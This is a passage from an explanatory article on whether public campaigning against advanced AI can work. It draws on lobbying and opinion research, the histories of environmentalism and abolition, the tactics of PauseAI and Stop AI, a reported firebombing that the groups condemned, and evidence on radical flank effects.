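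None of these experiments measured whether a bill became law. Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies connect lobbying to a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures record which groups lobbied on each bill.

### Do governments follow public opinion?

Even a campaign that wins over the public needs politicians to respond, and two well-known studies co-written by the American political scientist Benjamin Page reach different conclusions about whether they do. In 1983, he and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. In 2014, he and Martin Gilens examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and compared what average citizens, wealthy citizens and interest groups wanted. Average citizens had "little or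 no independent influence" once the other two groups were taken into account.

The two results can be reconciled because average and wealthy Americans often want the same things, so policy can follow majority opinion without the majority having caused it. The 1983 study also can't rule out that something else, such as a war, changed both opinion and policy.

The 2014 result suggests that the public's wish for slower AI development may achieve little against a well-funded industry. The earlier study is more encouraging for campaigners, but it found the closest match between opinion and policy on issues that people cared about and where opinion had changed a lot. On this evidence, making AI more important to people who already want safeguards would do more than increasing the number who want them.

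### Environmentalism and abolition

American environmentalism shows that major laws with bipartisan support can follow mass public action. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. By the end of that year, Richard Nixon, a Republican president, had created the Environmental Protection Agency and signed a strong Clean Air Act, which the Senate had passed with no votes against it. In 1990 another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed a law to reduce acid rain.

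Environmentalism later became one of the most partisan subjects in the country. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argued in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (2024) that this wasn't inevitable. The divide is wider than it used to be, wider than on most other American issues, and wider than in most other countries. A general rise in partisanship can't fully explain this. Environmental groups grew closer to the Democrats, while conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies campaigned against those groups.

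Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid this partisan division "at all costs". The history of environmentalism suggests they have some control over it, particularly through their choice of which politicians to work with. Early support from both parties probably isn't much protection, since environmentalists had it for two decades. But environmentalists won some of their most important laws before the parties divided, so if the same division is coming for AI, that is a reason to seek legislation soon.

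Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the campaign against the British slave trade. He says it changed the public's mind "very successful[ly], very quickly", although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. Campaigners formed a committee in 1787. By 1792 they had sent Parliament 519 petitions with roughly 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons had voted to end the trade gradually. But the House of Lords delayed, war with France made reform look dangerous, and Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807. Slavery itself continued in most British colonies until the 1830s.

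The abolitionists needed about five years to win over much of the public and another fifteen to get their law passed. Many people who fear superintelligence don't expect to have that long. The abolitionists' task was also simpler in one way, because a British law could stop British ships whether or not other countries agreed, but a British ban on superintelligence would leave American and Chinese companies free to build it.

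Rob Miles has doubted that movements deserve so much credit. In the 2023 dialogue that jacobjacob arranged, he compared activists to the foam on top of an enormous wave of economic change. He argued that cheap clean energy will do more for the climate than protests, just as birth control may have done more for women than campaigning did, though he added that activists helped by winning money for the research. Abolition is a partial counterexample, since Parliament ended the slave trade while it was still profitable. A ban on superintelligence would also be much easier to pass if there were a technical substitute, such as specialised AI that could deliver most of the medicines and profits that companies expect from superintelligence.

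### The movements nobody remembers

Abolition and environmentalism are famous because they won, at least for a time. Studying only such cases can make a useless tactic look essential. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 movements start, 900 hold marches, and 20 succeed, including 18 that marched. A historian who studied only the successes would find that 90% of them marched, even though the success rate was 2% with or without marches.

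| | Movements | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held marches | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Held no marches | 100 | 2 | 2% |

In this example, marching made no difference, but the historian would never notice because nobody writes books about the other 980 movements. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2008, when he warned against relying on a mass movement.

In 2008, Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth counted both the failures and the successes of resistance campaigns around the world. They found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. But most of these were large campaigns to overthrow a government or drive out an occupier, so 53% is a poor estimate of PauseAI's chances.

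Counting studies can mislead in a similar way. A reader of Social Change Lab's *Protest movements* objected that the report judged the strength of evidence by how many studies supported a conclusion. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a tactic that does nothing, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance. Better methods only partly solve this problem, because even the rainfall studies chose protests that were big enough to be worth studying.

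### Protests against AI companies

Protests about AI have been much smaller than the Tea Party rallies in the 2009 data, which drew 815 people on average. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, one of the best-known AI protests so far. Holly Elmore has said that PauseAI US's protests are often small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

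The groups differ over tactics. PauseAI forbids its members from doing anything illegal. Members of Stop AI, a smaller group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michael Trazzi told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him because a company could ignore it. He said the way to press a company was to come every day and be "actually annoying".

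The hunger strikers got news coverage, which is more than most protests of a few people achieve. It is much harder to tell whether they changed anyone's opinion. Climate protests have clearly raised attention to climate change, at least when they were large. According to Climate Emergency Fund, the 2019 school strikes led to big increases in online searches about the climate crisis in 46 countries. Millions of children took part in those strikes, so a few people fasting outside an office are unlikely to get a similar response.

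### Threats and a firebomb

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

The following April somebody threw the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that month that officers found a document in his backpack listing AI executives' names and home addresses, and that he had written online about existential risk. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's Discord, a public chat forum. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police arrested two other people, apparently unconnected to him, for shooting at the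 house.

The messages show that he spent time in PauseAI's forum, but not that the group made him violent. Someone already drawn to violence might seek out a group that shares his fears. Transformer points out that if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people, one might expect decades of climate warnings to have led to attacks on oil executives, but they haven't. It also suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. Both arguments are reasonable, but the climate comparison is imperfect because many climate campaigners ask for gradual change, while some AI campaigners say that a few companies may soon kill everyone.

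Some organisations police their own language for this reason. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

Quinnipiac's polls from before and after the firebombing of Altman's house show no large, lasting shift in how much harm Americans expect from AI. The polls are a crude guide to public opinion, but a better one than the comments on social media, which were often gleeful but didn't come from a representative sample. The attack could still have changed what people think of AI safety campaigners, which Quinnipiac's question didn't cover. A pollster who happened to be interviewing people that week could compare the answers from before and after 10 April.

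### Whether radicals help moderates

Social Change Lab has the most relevant evidence on the radical flank effect. In November 2022 it surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's main ring road for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, and a UN climate summit took place that month, so the protests may not have caused the whole increase.

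Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at the lab, gave Transformer a second example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the group with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Energy prices were rising steeply at the time, which would have made insulation more popular anyway. Rogers also warned that the effect can be negative, particularly if people turn to violence, because that can make the whole movement seem tarnished.

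Both groups broke the law without attacking anyone, so their record is a better guide to hunger strikes and blocked doorways than to petrol bombs. Their effect also depends on the public knowing a moderate alternative. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about fifty years, and someone annoyed by Just Stop Oil could easily support it instead. Few voters could name an AI safety organisation. If they first hear of one in a news story about a firebomb, they may assume that the others are like it.
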